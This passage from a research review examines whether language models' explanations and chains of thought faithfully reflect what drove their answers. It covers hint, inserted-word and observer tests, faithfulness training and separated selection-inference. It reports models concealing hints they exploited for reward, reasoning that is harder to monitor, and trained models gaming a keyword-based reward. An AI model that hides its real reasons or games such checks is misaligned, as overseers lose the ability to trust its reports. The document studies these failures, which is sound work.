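*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues, used six types of hint and found lower rates of acknowledgment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2 percent of the time. These figures come from the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using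 498 questions.

Young's faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the classification method. Overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young used three automatic methods to classify the same 10,276 replies. Small differences between models, or between studies that use different classification methods, therefore mean little.

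A keyword count in the same study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the private reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint and suppress it. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

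Most influences on a real classification are less obvious than a stated opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 models with cues that either stated a preference or only implied it, placed in the user's message or in a software tool's output. In all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to acknowledge implied cues than stated ones, and cues from a tool than cues from the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information.

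### What an unmentioned hint means

Any short account of a large calculation has to omit something, so a model may leave out a hint but report the rest of its reasoning accurately. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones.

They first ran the test on three small models and found that at least 80 percent of the explanations failed. They then sampled 128 replies to each question, to see whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. Let *n* be the number of replies that follow the hint and *c* the number of those that mention it. The chance that at least one of *k* replies mentions it is

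faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. Suppose 10 replies follow the hint and 2 of them mention it. A single reply mentions it 20 percent of the time. With three replies, the chance is 1 − 56 ÷ 120, or 53 percent.

For the professor hint, the chance rose to almost 90 percent with 16 replies from Gemma-3-4b but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. Extra replies made little difference when the hint was a black square or a piece of metadata. The results therefore support the argument for some hints but not others. Even when a hint turns up somewhere in 16 replies, a user who sees only one reply will usually not see it mentioned.

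Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether the answer depended on the written reasoning, using a method from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut its reasoning short after each sentence, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue, and then asked for an answer. On algebra problems, the full chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did less than 10 percent of the time, so the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

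When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of the "unfaithful" cases in many settings, and in 60 percent in one. Those answers therefore depended on the reasoning, even though it never mentioned the hint. But an answer can depend on a misleading argument. If a model follows the professor's hint, invents an argument for "Hohokam" and then bases its answer on that argument, it will pass this test even though its explanation leaves out the professor's influence.

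Studies disagree about how model size affects faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models often produced less faithful reasoning, while Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models explained their answers better. A distinction drawn by Siegel and colleagues accounts for much of the disagreement. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and an explanation is faithful in the explanatory sense if it describes what affected the answer. A large model may not need written reasoning to answer an easy science question, in which case its reasoning is not causally faithful, but it may still be good at identifying which facts in the question mattered.

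### Inserted words and long explanations

Siegel and colleagues use a less conspicuous hint. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a text, run the model again and check whether its explanation mentions the new word. One item described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and the task was to judge whether it followed that the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B assigned "neutral" a probability of 99.8 percent. With "greyish" added to describe the building, it assigned 93.8 percent to "entailment", meaning that it does follow. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the greyish building.

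An earlier version of this test counted only how often explanations mentioned the words that had changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire text in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore also measure how often explanations mention words that had no effect.

In a hypothetical example, researchers insert 1,000 words, and 20 of them change the model's answer. They run the test twice, first asking for comprehensive explanations and then for concise ones.

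| Explanations | Mention a word that changed the answer | Mention a word that did not | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 16 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 0.08 |
| Concise | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 0.27 |

Comprehensive explanations do better on the older score, at 80 percent against 50 for the concise ones, but concise explanations do better on the correlation between a word's effect and its mention. This is because unnecessary mentions lower the correlation sharply when influential words are rare, as they often are. On one dataset, only 1.4 percent of the insertions changed the same Qwen model's answer.

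Neither score fairly measures a model that can write both kinds of explanation. Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC, the area under the curve formed by plotting the two rates of mention for each length of explanation. A score of 0.5 means the mentions contain no information about what mattered, and 1 is perfect. The invented model would score 0.755.

The study covered 75 models from 13 families, with up to 72 billion parameters, and made 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets. Within each family, the larger models scored higher, and all the measures rose with task accuracy. This is broader evidence that size helps than Kalyvas and colleagues got from testing ten models. But the tasks involved common sense, where a sensible explanation is usually close to the true one. Siegel and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

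### Helping an observer predict other answers

The fourth test measures how useful an explanation is for predicting the model. If a model says it judged a patient to be at risk because of age, an observer should be able to guess what it will say about a similar but younger patient. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into the following procedure:

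1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer, which is another language model, sees the question and answer but not the explanation. It predicts the first model's answer to a similar question.
3. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the similar question, and the researchers score both predictions.

The raw gain is the rise in the observer's accuracy. It has less room to grow when the observer is already doing well, so Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain possible:

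normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts 70 percent of a model's answers correctly without explanations and 78 percent with them. The raw gain is 8 points, and the normalised gain is 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or 27 percent, which means the observer makes about a quarter fewer mistakes with the explanations. For a more predictable model, accuracy might rise from 90 to 93 percent, a raw gain of only 3 points but a normalised gain of 30 percent.

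Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person, such as a patient or an employee, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction. The questions in each pair came from real records that differed in at most two features. Averaged over five observers, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model, a normalised gain of 11.0 to 36.5 percent.

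These gains are real but leave most of the observers' mistakes uncorrected. Some mistakes are unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. By repeating the questions, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect observer could reach a normalised gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were 35.6 and 34.9 percent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

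Explanations can also mislead. In roughly 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, an explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one question, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. An observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

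A plausible explanation might help the observer even if it contained nothing specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gain in each case.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
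| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Models' own explanations consistently helped the observer more than another model's did, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The table also supports a more modest reading, because another model's explanation provides about 88 to 95 percent of the benefit. Most of what helps the observer is therefore general knowledge about how such questions get answered. The rest could also arise without introspection, since a model that generally treats age as important will tend both to use age and to mention it.

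The study used short profiles with a fixed set of features, which makes it easy to find two questions that are nearly the same. Reviews and news articles rarely have such close matches. The observers were also language models, and people might learn more or less than they did from the same explanations.

### The case against the tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing methods for evaluating faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Their objections fall hardest on tests that change the input and compare the answers:

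- A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run proves little.
- A trivial change, such as removing a comma, can alter the answer.
- A model may answer from general knowledge and ignore the text, or refuse to answer when a text has odd gaps.
- When a model writes the edited text itself, the text may contain patterns that the model favours for unrelated reasons.

If these objections are right, they weaken the removal tests most, including those of Madsen and colleagues and of Brandl and Eberle. They weaken the evidence from a failed test less than the evidence from a passed one. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that an unchanged answer after the cited words are removed can be evidence that the explanation was unfaithful.

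The last objection could apply to the flip rates that Kalyvas and colleagues report, because each model classifies text that it wrote. If it does, their finding about size partly reflects how well large models write text that they then classify as intended.

The inserted-word results withstand objections better. If an irrelevant adjective, such as "greyish" to describe a building, changes a model's answer, the adjective is part of what produced that answer, and an explanation that omits it is at least incomplete. This is true even if the result is just an example of the model's sensitivity to trivial changes. The objection about single runs does apply to both these results and the hint tests, because some answers would have changed without the added word or hint. Repeating each question many times would largely solve that problem.

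The observer test is the least open to criticism. Herrewijnen and colleagues set this kind of test aside in a footnote, and Mayne and colleagues use real records and estimate the effect of randomness. The position paper also claims that language models have no access to the processes that generate their answers. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, which is some evidence, though not decisive, against the strongest version of that claim.

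Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by whether people can act on them, as well as by faithfulness. They suggest, for instance, that a model set out the evidence for and against a diagnosis and leave the decision to a doctor. They consider it unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation, so the problem of measuring faithfulness remains.

### One test for selectors and language models

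None of these studies includes a trained selector, and the comparison of Llama with selective methods on beer and hotel reviews measured only agreement with annotators. Running a standard faithfulness test on both Llama and the selective methods would not by itself make the comparison fair.

Sufficiency measures how much probability the classifier loses when it receives only the rationale. This favours selectors, because their predictor always receives only the rationale. Suppose the selector picks a full stop and the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. Testing the predictor on the same full stop gives 0.90 again, so the sufficiency score is zero, the best possible. Any other selection, even a random one, would also score zero. A language model might give "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the whole review and 0.80 on the phrase it quotes. Its score of 0.15 is worse, even if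 the phrase was the main reason for its answer and part of the loss comes from the fragment being unusual input.

Testers could give the predictor the full text for comparison, but it never receives that text in normal use. To measure comprehensiveness, testers could remove "beautiful" and run the whole selective model again, but the selector may pick "clear" instead and the label may stay the same. The score would then be poor, even though "beautiful" was the only word the predictor saw the first time.

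A fairer approach would treat both systems as black boxes that take in a review and return a label and some quoted words. An observer would see the label and quotation for one review and predict the system's label for a similar review, as in the test by Mayne and colleagues. A selector that signals "positive" with a full stop would do badly despite the guarantee of exclusion, because the full stop would not help the observer predict how the system labels other reviews.

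The language model would have to quote about as many words as the selector, since a longer explanation can give the observer more information. The test would also need pairs of reviews that differ in only a few details. Such pairs are rare among real reviews, so someone would have to write the variants. People would be a safer choice than the language model under test.

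## Can a language model be trained or constrained to explain itself faithfully?

Researchers have tried to make self-explanations more faithful by changing either what a model learns or what it can read. Fine-tuning on task labels makes the model a better classifier but does little for its explanations. Faithfulness training, which uses the model's own behaviour to teach it which words to cite, produces large gains, mostly on tests that resemble the training. Hiding most of the text when the model answers, so that it has to work from the evidence it quoted, restores part of the guarantee that selective methods offer.

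### Fine-tuning on labels

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked five models to list the words that supported a label. The models were Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, all from 2023 or 2024. They used three datasets:

- e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither
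- FEVER, where it checks a claim against a passage of evidence
- MedicalBios, where it works out a person's medical occupation from a short biography

They compared the prompted lists with attribution methods such as Input×Gradient, which combines each word's vector with the gradient of the label's score. For the three open models, they repeated the tests after ten epochs of fine-tuning on labels.

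In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence describes five children chasing a ball and the second describes ten children playing. Annotators marked "five" and "ten" as the reason for the contradiction, while Llama-3 listed "children" and "playing". To test faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the listed words, ran the classification again and counted how often the label changed. They included texts a model had misclassified, which Brandl and Eberle had left out.

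Before fine-tuning, the open models labeled 31 to 38 percent of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, about what guessing among three labels would give. Llama-2, Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first) more than 80 percent of the time.

A removal test can't distinguish good explanations from bad ones if the model answers "entailment" whatever it reads. Masking any words leaves the answer unchanged, so every explanation scores zero. The true explanation is that the model always answers "entailment", which no list of words from the text can express.

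The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI labels that changed, before and after fine-tuning.

| Words masked | Mistral | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own list | 1.0 → 16.3 | 1.3 → 33.0 | 15.3 → 22.3 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.0 → 41.3 | 2.0 → 46.0 | 22.7 → 46.0 |
| Random words | 0.3 → 27.0 | 1.3 → 26.7 | 18.0 → 28.3 |
| Human rationale | 0.7 → 50.0 | 1.0 → 50.0 | 24.0 → 51.0 |
| Every word | 0.0 → 68.7 | 0.0 → 57.3 | 79.0 → 81.3 |

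Before fine-tuning, Mistral and Llama-2 gave the same answer to a blank text as to the original. Llama-3 usually changed its answer when the researchers removed every word, but when they masked only a few, it made little difference which ones they chose.

Fine-tuning raised the score for the models' own lists, but this doesn't show that the explanations improved. Mistral's score rose by 15 points, while the score for random words rose by 27. The scores rose because the test had started to work, and with the test working, Mistral and Llama-3 were worse than random selection at naming influential words.

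After fine-tuning, Input×Gradient beat the prompted lists for all three models on all three datasets. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are more faithful, but some of the gaps are tiny. For Llama-2 on MedicalBios, the difference of 2.7 points amounts to about three biographies. The prompted lists were also at a disadvantage, because a model could list too few words or words that weren't in the text, while an attribution method always supplied the right number.

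The flip rate can be misleading in other ways. On FEVER, Mistral before fine-tuning changed 12.2 percent of its answers when the researchers masked random words, but only 1.7 percent when they masked everything. Some of the changes under random masking probably happened because text with gaps is unusual. On MedicalBios, where the open models already got 83 to 90 percent right, fine-tuning lowered the flip rate for their own lists. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to use more cues, so losing a few words mattered less. If so, a lower flip rate is weak evidence that the explanations got worse.

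Label fine-tuning didn't reliably improve agreement with annotators either. On e-SNLI, the F1 for words Llama-3 chose when prompted fell from 43.1 to 30.0, close to the 26.5 for random words, while the F1 for Input×Gradient rose from 44.6 to 49.2. The label-tuned Llama's quotations from the beer reviews, by contrast, improved greatly. Llama-3 perhaps got worse at producing a list because it had been trained for ten epochs to produce a single label. In this agreement test, Fayyaz and colleagues also told the model the correct label, so it was often justifying an answer it wouldn't have given.

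Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found much the same with Tulu-2, an instruction-following version of Llama-2. Training on correct labels raised accuracy to about 90 percent on three tasks. But when they asked the model for the single most important word and removed it, its answers usually changed about as often as before training, or less often. On news topics, the share of changed answers fell from 24.8 to 12.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

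### Teaching a model which word mattered

Doi and colleagues used label training only as a comparison. Their main experiment trained the model on explanations built from its own behaviour. One of their examples is the sentence "I hate waking up early", and the probabilities here are invented:

1. The model classifies the sentence as negative, with a probability of 0.95.
2. A program blanks out one word at a time and records the new probability. Without "early" it is 0.93, and without "hate" it is 0.40.
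3. The influence of a word is the drop in probability, so "early" scores 0.02 and "hate" scores 0.55.
4. "Hate" becomes the target answer when the model is asked for the most important word.

They built about 50,000 such examples for each task and mixed in 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other skills. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, comparing pairs of sentences from SNLI (the dataset behind e-SNLI) and sorting news by topic. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed when they removed the word the model named.

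| Task | 7B model, before → after | 13B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 12.0 → 30.0 | 14.0 → 25.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 19.9 → 45.7 | 17.7 → 29.9 |
| News topics | 24.8 → 19.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |

The scores after training look low partly because many texts have no single word whose removal would change the answer. On tweets, even removing the target words changed only 34.2 percent of the 7B model's answers and 30.4 percent of the 13B model's. Both trained models came fairly close to these rates.

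The test is nearly the same as the training, because the program chose the target words by blanking them out and the evaluation blanks out the word the model names. Doi and colleagues therefore tried other tasks and other kinds of explanation. A 13B model trained to name important words in tweets scored 7.2 points higher than the untrained model on sentence pairs and 4.4 points higher on news. It also got better at changing its own answer by deleting or replacing words in tweets, which it had not been trained to do.

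Doi and colleagues see this as a sign of a more general ability, noting that the trained model named words such as "hate" for tweets and "Iraq" or "Google" for news. But a person who knew nothing about the model would pick the same words, so training may only have taught it what usually matters in a text. Its explanations would still be more useful, but they would be least reliable when the model relied on something unusual.

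The training also changed the classifier. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but in their figures, accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0 to 53.2 percent for the 7B model and from 81.5 to 59.7 percent for the 13B model after training to name words. Accuracy on tweets rose. A more faithful explanation is not clearly an improvement if the classifier it explains has become much worse.

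### Rewarding a model for mentioning what changed its answer

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train free-text explanations, starting from the inserted-word test. In the paper's example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. Adding the word "secretly" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take credit, so a faithful explanation should mention that word.

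The reward also covers words that change nothing, which the explanation should leave out:

reward = 1 if the word changed the answer and the explanation mentions it, or if neither is true; otherwise 0

For each text, the model writes 16 explanations. Suppose four of them include the word "secretly" and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0. Training then makes explanations like the four more likely and those like the twelve less likely. If all 16 leave the word out, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that text.

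Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would therefore earn an average reward of only 0.5. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B separately on two kinds of insertion: a random adjective or adverb, and an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The training data came from e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. They tested each model on held-out questions from the same datasets and on two datasets not used in training, one about common sense and one whose questions each require several facts.

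As in the earlier test by Siegel and colleagues, the score is the correlation between an insertion's effect and whether the model mentions it. A model would score 0.66 if it mentioned 83 of 100 insertions that mattered and 17 of 100 that didn't.

| Model and insertion | Same datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
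| Llama, opinion | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The gains are large on familiar datasets. On new datasets, they carry over well for opinions in Qwen, partly for opinions in Llama, and hardly at all for random words. Opinions come from a small set of templates, so a model can learn to recognise them in any dataset, whereas a random word could be any of thousands and the model has to work out whether that particular word mattered.

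Transfer from one kind of insertion to the other was also weak. Llama's best score across kinds on the familiar datasets was 0.178. Cheah and colleagues say this score came from training on random words and testing on opinions, and suggest that the harder task had taught Llama an abstract rule. Their results table shows that it came from training on opinions and testing on random words. Llama trained on random words scored only 0.057 on opinions, barely above its starting point of 0.038, so the table does not support their suggested explanation.

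Cheah and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning to teach models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The figures in the text and the table don't match, so it is hard to say how well this worked. But they report that models trained this way still failed to mention the influence when explaining their answers. If that is right, recognising an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

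### Learning the test

The reward checks only whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, not whether the explanation presents it as a reason. In one of the paper's examples, the explanation includes the word without giving it as a reason for the answer. The question asks what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. When the nonsense word "tutorially" was inserted into one option, Llama switched to the other, that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation was that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a "tutorially" fashion.

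This explanation contradicts the answer and includes no mention of the odd word's effect on it. It still received the full reward because it contained "tutorially". It would have failed the stricter rule that Chua and Evans used for hints. A second language model could apply that rule during training with some extra computation, but the trained model might then learn to write explanations that pass the check without being faithful.

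Cheah and colleagues looked for two other shortcuts. The models didn't start copying large parts of the question into their explanations, but they did write shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence. A shorter explanation is less likely to name an irrelevant word, but it gives the reader less information.

The balanced data may make the trained models look more useful than they would be in practice. Llama's correlation of 0.536 for random words corresponds to mentioning about 77 of 100 words that mattered and 23 of 100 that didn't. Siegel and colleagues found that 1.4 percent of insertions mattered on one dataset. At that rate, the model would mention about 11 of the 14 words that mattered in 1,000 insertions and about 227 of the 986 that didn't, so fewer than one in twenty of the words it mentioned would have influenced the prediction.

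There is also some doubt about what the gains measure. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered to the original model and kept the same records throughout training, but some went out of date as the model changed. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old records. They didn't measure whether the model's answers remained as accurate.

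### Two calls, one of which sees only the quotation

Instead of training the model to report what it used, a user can limit what it has available. The simplest version takes two separate requests. For the Pilsner review, it might run as follows, with the replies invented:

1. The first call receives the whole review and a request to copy the words that show whether the drinker liked the beer's appearance. It returns "crisp yellow almost orange with a thin head".
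2. A program checks that these words appear in the review exactly as quoted. Anything else, such as a comment that the drinker seems pleased, is cut.
3. The second call starts a new conversation. It receives the quotation and the question of whether this description of a beer's appearance is positive or negative, and it answers "positive".
4. The user sees the answer and the quotation.

If *x* is the review and *q* the quotation, then

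q = first call(x)
answer = second call(q)

The input to the second call omits the closing remark that contains "excellent", so the guarantee of exclusion holds for that call only. FRESH similarly fixes the rationale before passing it to a separate classifier.

After quoting its evidence, the model must answer in a new conversation, because the full review is still present in the original one. *SelfElicit* (2025) describes a method that has this problem. It finds the important sentences in a passage and puts markers around them before the model answers. Finding them takes very little computation, only one extra generated token, but the model can still use any sentence in the passage. *Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate* (2024) proposes both one-step and two-step prompts for tasks such as fact checking. A two-step prompt restores the guarantee only if the second step has no access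 to the original text.

### What can still get through

The first call has the same weakness as a selector. It reads the whole review, so it may label the review positive because of "excellent" and then quote only "crisp yellow". The second call's answer is based on the quotation, but the user never sees the reason for the original decision.

The two-call procedure has one advantage over jointly trained selectors. The two calls have not been trained to work together, so there is no obvious way for a code to develop between them in which a full stop means "positive". Fine-tuning both calls together for accuracy would remove that advantage.

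A quotation can also lose the context that gives it meaning. Suppose a reviewer writes that the last bottle was murky but this one pours clear. If the first call returns only "murky", the second will probably answer "negative", which would be faithful to the quotation but wrong about the review. Longer quotations reduce this risk but make it harder for the user to see which words mattered.

In the second call, the model can also use knowledge from its training. If the quotation names a famous beer, the model may have learned that drinkers rate it highly. If the quotation is uninformative, such as "with a head", the model may predict a positive label because most beer reviews are positive. In both cases, the user would see the quotation and assume that the answer came from it. One way to check is to run the second call with an empty quotation, or one from another review, and measure how often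 it still gives the right label for the original review.

### Experiments with separate selection and inference

The best-documented experiments use logic problems, where each fact stands in its own sentence. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each step of reasoning between two calls to a language model. The selection call receives the question and all the facts, and picks a few facts. The inference call receives only those facts and draws a conclusion, which is added to the list of facts for the next step. For example, if the question is what Emily is afraid of, the selection call picks the facts that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and the inference call concludes that Emily is afraid of mice.

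The inference call doesn't include the question. This is stricter than the beer review procedure, where the second call has to specify that the model is judging a beer's appearance. Without the question, the model can't guess an answer and ignore the facts.

When Creswell and colleagues let the model select facts by writing freely, it often made them up. They therefore had the model score every fact in the list and took the one with the highest score, repeating this until the selection was complete. This rules out invented evidence but requires scoring all the facts again for each choice.

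On ten sets of logic problems, a model with 7 billion parameters got 58.75 percent right with this method, 41.32 percent with a chain of thought, and 2.94 percent when it answered directly. The comparison with direct answering exaggerates the method's benefit, because the model had to produce the exact wording of the answer. Direct answering reached 57.31 percent when the model could choose from a list of options, although that is an easier test. The comparison with the chain of thought is more informative, since the model had to write out the answer in both cases.

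Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, later fine-tuned separate models for selection and inference. They never trained the whole system on the accuracy of its final answers, which removes the pressure that leads selective methods to encode answers in their selections. The selection model identifies sentences by number, so it can't alter them, and another model determines when there is enough information to answer. On school science questions with irrelevant facts mixed in, a comparison model that wrote its whole proof and answer in one go made up facts in 60 percent of problems, compared with 0 percent, to the nearest percent, for the separated system.

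They also tested whether each system relied on stored knowledge by giving it the facts from a different question. The separated system answered 9.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 30.0 percent for the model that wrote a proof and then an answer, and 23.0 percent for another comparison model. With the right facts, the systems scored 72.4, 64.6 and 50.0 percent, respectively.

The score of 9.4 percent is good evidence that the system depended on its facts, but it doesn't show that the system had no useful knowledge of its own. The system could reply "unknown", and each such reply to a question with the wrong facts lowered its score. The comparison models had to choose an option. With four options, as in the paper's example, guessing alone would score about 25 percent, so their results may be due to lucky guesses as much as to memory.

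Neither of these studies tested reviews. Selecting whole sentences from a list of plain facts is easier than extracting a phrase from a drinker's description. The models are also from 2022, and newer ones should be better both at finding evidence and at answering without it.

### Accuracy and computing costs

The fairest test of how separation affects accuracy compares Creswell and Shanahan's separated system with their version that writes a proof in one go but uses the same final model to answer. Without a search over alternative lines of reasoning, the separated system scored 1.6 to 6.1 points lower. With the search, it ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.7 points higher. Hiding the text therefore reduced accuracy modestly on these problems, and extra computation made up for some of the loss.

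| Approach | Change in accuracy | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|
| Label fine-tuning (Doi and colleagues, 7B) | 15 to 16 points higher | about 8 GPU hours |
| Training to name influential words (Doi and colleagues, 7B) | 6.7 points higher on tweets, 7.5 lower on sentence pairs, 21.8 lower on news | about 8 GPU hours, plus 21 to build the training data |
| Rewarding mentions (Cheah and colleagues, 8B) | not measured | about 60 hours on one consumer graphics card |
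| Separate selection and inference (Creswell and Shanahan, 7B) | 6.1 points lower to 2.7 higher | no total given; several model calls per answer |

The hours aren't directly comparable, because Doi and colleagues used faster, data-centre hardware. Training also happens only once, while separate calls add computation to every answer. For a beer review, the addition should be small, since the second call reads only the question and a short quotation. Anyone who wants to know how often the restriction changes the label on their own texts can also ask the model to label the full review and count how often the two labels differ. The reviews where they differ are worth reading, because the quotation probably left out something that mattered.
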